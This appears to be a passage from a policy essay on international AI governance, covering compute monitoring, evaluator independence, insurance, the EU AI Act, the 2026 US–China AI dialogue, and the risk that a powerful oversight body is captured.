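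A collective body could cut off chips to anyone it found in breach if the exporting states agreed to refuse them export licences. Using this against the United States would be much harder. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory cut off American companies' chip supply, but Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American parts.

Every government has some control over access to its own market, and a group of governments can use this control together. From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol banned CFC imports from states outside the treaty, which gave exporting states a reason to join. States could similarly bar any AI model that a common body had not certified. If such a group provided $15 billion of a company's $60 billion in annual sales, the company would probably accept a two-month delay for testing to protect those sales,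 but it might not give up a model that it expected to earn $100 billion. A sales ban also would not stop the company from training the model and using it internally.

Compute monitoring is the main way to check that developers obey limits on training. Chipmakers would record the buyer of each advanced chip, and inspectors would check that the chip was where the owner said. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal large undeclared data centres. It is harder to find out what a known chip is doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model they are training. The developer would also keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of it to check that they led from one snapshot to the next.

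Sampling would make inspection practical. If a developer secretly used 1% of a million registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would miss smuggled chips, which would not be on the register. Chip designers and data-centre owners control the necessary equipment, and their governments can order them to cooperate. An international agency could then keep the register and employ the inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

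Outside evaluators can examine models that a company never sells, but for now the company decides whether to give them access. The Korea Times says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that there is no common benchmark. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may also prefer a lenient one, as sellers of mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. A collective body could set common thresholds, assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the companies. Governments would still worry about spies. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily give the other's nationals the same access to its best models that an employee has, so evaluators might come from third countries and report only whether a model had crossed a threshold.

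Legislators and courts control liability, and it works only if the company can pay. Compulsory insurance would help, and shipping provides a model. Under an international convention, owners of large oil tankers must carry insurance against spills, and member states must check that tankers entering their ports have it, even if the ship's own country has not joined. An AI treaty could similarly make insurance a condition of sale. The collective body would set the standard of care, and insurers would charge careless companies more. Liability suits smaller accidents, because after a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, no insurer could cover the losses and nobody would collect damages.

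Company charters and boards could stop a dangerous decision before it caused harm. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the company's board and has a safety committee that can halt a release, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in 2025. Formal rights like these can fail under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

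Staff could instead have formal power. The political scientist Isabelle Ferreras wants workers as well as investors to have a significant role in corporate decisions. Patel and Wilson say this idea still needs some companies to champion it. Employees who want a slowdown might vote for one, although many also own shares that could lose value. A collective body would have such power only if the company's charter gave it a seat or a veto, which shareholders, legislators or the holders of special voting rights would have to approve.

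### What exists in late 2026

Four existing arrangements put some outside pressure on AI companies or governments:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators the companies engage | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Six American companies | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
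| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Fines and orders to withdraw a model |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nobody | No agreed penalty |

The evaluator pledges could produce useful information, but any company can withdraw its pledge. They also haven't led to much work with governments. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call on governments to act together but have failed to participate meaningfully in UN discussions of AI. Several companies sit on the ITU's new commission, so he presumably meant the formal talks.

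On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still change how the companies behave if customers or insurers began to demand the audits. The accord gives no role to other countries, even though hundreds of millions of their citizens use these companies' products.

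Of the four arrangements, only the EU's rules for general-purpose models carry legal penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. American voters have no say in these rules, just as Europeans had none in the Fable directive. A company could respond by leaving Europe, and the US government could threaten tariffs on its behalf. The Commission's power over a frontier company therefore depends on how much that company needs European customers and how much pressure European governments can withstand.

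The US–China dialogue includes the two governments that matter most for the pace of AI, but none of its stated aims would limit what either country builds. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI safety channel at their September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice on testing, keep human judgement in control and create a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

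Bessent also returned from Shenzhen saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

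The understanding would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds would count as "involved", and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. A hotline for reporting incidents may be more useful, because each government could check the other's account against what its own experts had seen.

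The Korea Times proposes starting with a slowdown, which would allow time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and shared monitoring of incidents. Landemore and Tang think the parties need verification before they will slow down. If both are right, neither step can come first. Starting small may solve this problem. Companies could delay one training run for six weeks, let evaluators confirm the delay, and then agree on a longer one. A company that cheated would gain little in the first round, and the others would learn whom to trust.

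Even this would need political support that the White House has not offered. VOA reported that at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

### The danger of a body that can bind everyone

Landemore and Tang say that slowing AI does not require placing it under a single world power. This is reassuring if the race is a stag hunt, in which every party prefers joint restraint to a lone lead, because inspectors and a trusted witness could then secure restraint without any power to punish. But if some party prefers a lone lead, somebody must be able to impose a penalty larger than the value of that lead, even on the United States and China. An institution that could do this might itself become the greatest concentration of control.

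When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could use another company's model. If a world body controlled all licences and chip supplies, anyone it refused would have no alternative. Its inspectors would also know every laboratory's secrets. A group that captured the body could stop all rivals from training new models, on the pretext of safety, while secretly letting a friendly company continue. That would give the group the lasting lead needed for an AI-enabled coup. The draft treaty on superintelligence discussed earlier accepts some risk of this kind, in a body that two governments would control.

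A body that could only publish inspectors' findings would be almost harmless, and quite useful in a stag hunt. It would become more dangerous with each additional power, such as setting thresholds, cutting off chip supplies or fining companies. Proposals for such bodies usually include safeguards, each of which has a drawback.

The most familiar safeguard is to divide powers. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the separation of powers and federalism to AI, with checks among the people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems, which they count as a fourth actor in society. In a world body, inspectors could establish the facts, an assembly could decide whether they amounted to a breach, and member states could impose the penalty. Suppose each of the three independently has a 10% chance of being in the wrong hands. If all three must agree to a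 penalty, the chance that one group controls the whole process is at most 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of them is in the wrong hands, and could block a badly needed penalty, is about 27%.

The three would probably not be independent, because a powerful state could put pressure on all of them. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors also say their design assumes liberal-democratic states with market economies, and they leave other systems to a separate inquiry. This is a large gap for a world body, which could achieve little without China.

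A narrow mandate might limit the body to training runs above a fixed threshold and forbid it to own models or favour particular companies. Such limits are hard to keep. The threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, so the body might eventually inspect universities and small firms instead of a dozen companies. Requiring member states to vote again before the rules cover a new class of developers would at least make the expansion visible.

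Rotation is harder to apply to staff than to citizens. Assembly members can go home after a year, but officials who had spent fifteen years briefing assemblies would know far more and could steer their decisions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most of its staff to seven years and loses some expertise as a result. But short terms did not protect its independence. In 2002 its members dismissed the director-general, José Bustani, under American pressure, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. A monitoring body that both the United States and China are supposed to believe would need stronger protection against either government removing its head.

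A right of exit lets a state escape a body that abuses its power, but it also lets a state leave to race for a lead in AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. For AI, the notice period should be longer than the time a state would need to gain a decisive lead, and inspections should continue until it ends, so that the other parties can see the danger in time to respond. A right of exit protects large states much better than small ones, because the United States could leave and carry on with its own chips, while Kenya might lose its supply.

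Expiry dates force a body to keep justifying its existence and give weaker members some bargaining power at each renewal. But they also give the parties a date to prepare for. If everyone knows that the limits will end in December 2030, a company has good reason to stockpile chips that year, and its rivals have good reason to start earlier. The powers to fine companies and cut off chip supplies could expire every few years unless a broad majority renewed them. Inspections should have no fixed end date, because they do the least harm if abused and the parties would need them most if the limits lapsed.
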